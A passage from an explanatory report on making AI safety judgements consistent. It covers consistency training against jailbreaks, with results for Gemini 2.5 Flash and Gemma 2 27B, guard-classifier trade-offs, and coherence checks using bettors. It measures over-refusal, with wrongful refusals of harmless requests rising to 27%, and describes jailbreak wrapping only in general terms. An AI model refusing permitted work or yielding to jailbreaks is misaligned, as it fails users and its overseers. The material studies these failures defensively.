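| Granite Guardian 3.1, 2 billion | 49.4% | 30.3% |
| ShieldGemma, 9 billion | 9.7% | 4.0% |
| ShieldGemma, 2 billion | 11.5% | 10.2% |

The training made all six models less likely to let an unsafe response through because of its style, but it made three of them more likely to block a harmless one for the same reason.

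Irpan and colleagues measured this trade-off in chatbots that refuse harmful requests themselves. They started with requests that a model refused when asked plainly but answered when the requests were wrapped in a jailbreak, text designed to get past a model's safety training. One method trained the model to give the wrapped request the response it had given to the plain one. The other trained the model's internal activations to match on the text that the two versions shared. The table shows the results for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The prompts in both sets of harmless requests look harmful.

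| Training | Harmful requests answered (ClearHarm) | Harmless requests answered (XSTest) | Harmless requests answered (WildJailbreak) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 89.5% | 98.1% |
| Match the response | 2.9% | 77.9% | 73.1% |
| Match the activations | 52.2% | 81.4% | 95.2% |

Matching the response stopped nearly all the jailbreaks, but refusals of the harmless requests in WildJailbreak rose from about 2% to 27%. Ordinary users would see a smaller increase, since few of their requests look so suspicious. The method also doesn't always raise refusals this much. On the open model Gemma 2 27B, it cut harmful answers from 71.3% to 3.5%, while the share of harmless requests the model answered fell by less than 3 percentage points on each set. Irpan and colleagues deliberately left out the usual training examples of harmless requests that look harmful, and they expect adding them would reduce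 the wrongful refusals.

These methods train the model to repeat its response to the plain request, so they can make it consistently unsafe if that response is unsafe. Irpan and colleagues avoided this by keeping only requests that the model had refused in their plain form. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) reports a finding by Africa and Mani (2026) that consistency training can worsen misalignment a model already has. Similarly, training a harm estimator to rate every wording of a request the same could spread an underestimate from one wording to the others.

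### Relations that nobody checked

Each of these remedies covers only the relations that someone has built into it. A system that takes the highest estimate over ten paraphrases may never compare its estimate for "harm by any route" with the sum of its estimates for the separate routes. A linear program can find every inconsistency among 14 statements and still miss one that involves a fifteenth.

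Training sometimes helps beyond the relations it covers. Dragonevskiy's bettor used only pairs of statements, but the models also became more coherent on sets of three that link comparisons, such as "A is older than B" and "B is older than C". He didn't see a clear improvement on statements joined by "and" in the first experiment. He also trained a model from another family, Phi-3.5, and tested it on a Russian phrase for negation that had not appeared in training. Only part of what the model had learned about negation carried over to the new phrase. The median profit was 0.0052, far below the 0.126 for a model trained without the bettor, but almost 700 times the profit on the phrase used in training.

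Designers can widen the range of checks by automating the search for new ones. Andrews suggests using a second model to propose new questions based on where the first has failed. Dragonevskiy tried a simple version of this by replacing his fixed bettor with a small neural network that chose among eight bets. Four could make a guaranteed profit from incoherent answers, and four were decoys based on false logical relations. The bets weren't labelled as genuine or decoy, but by the end of training the network was putting 75% of its money on the genuine ones, up from about half. However, it could only choose from bets Dragonevskiy had written, while an asker can try a kind of rewording that nobody has listed.
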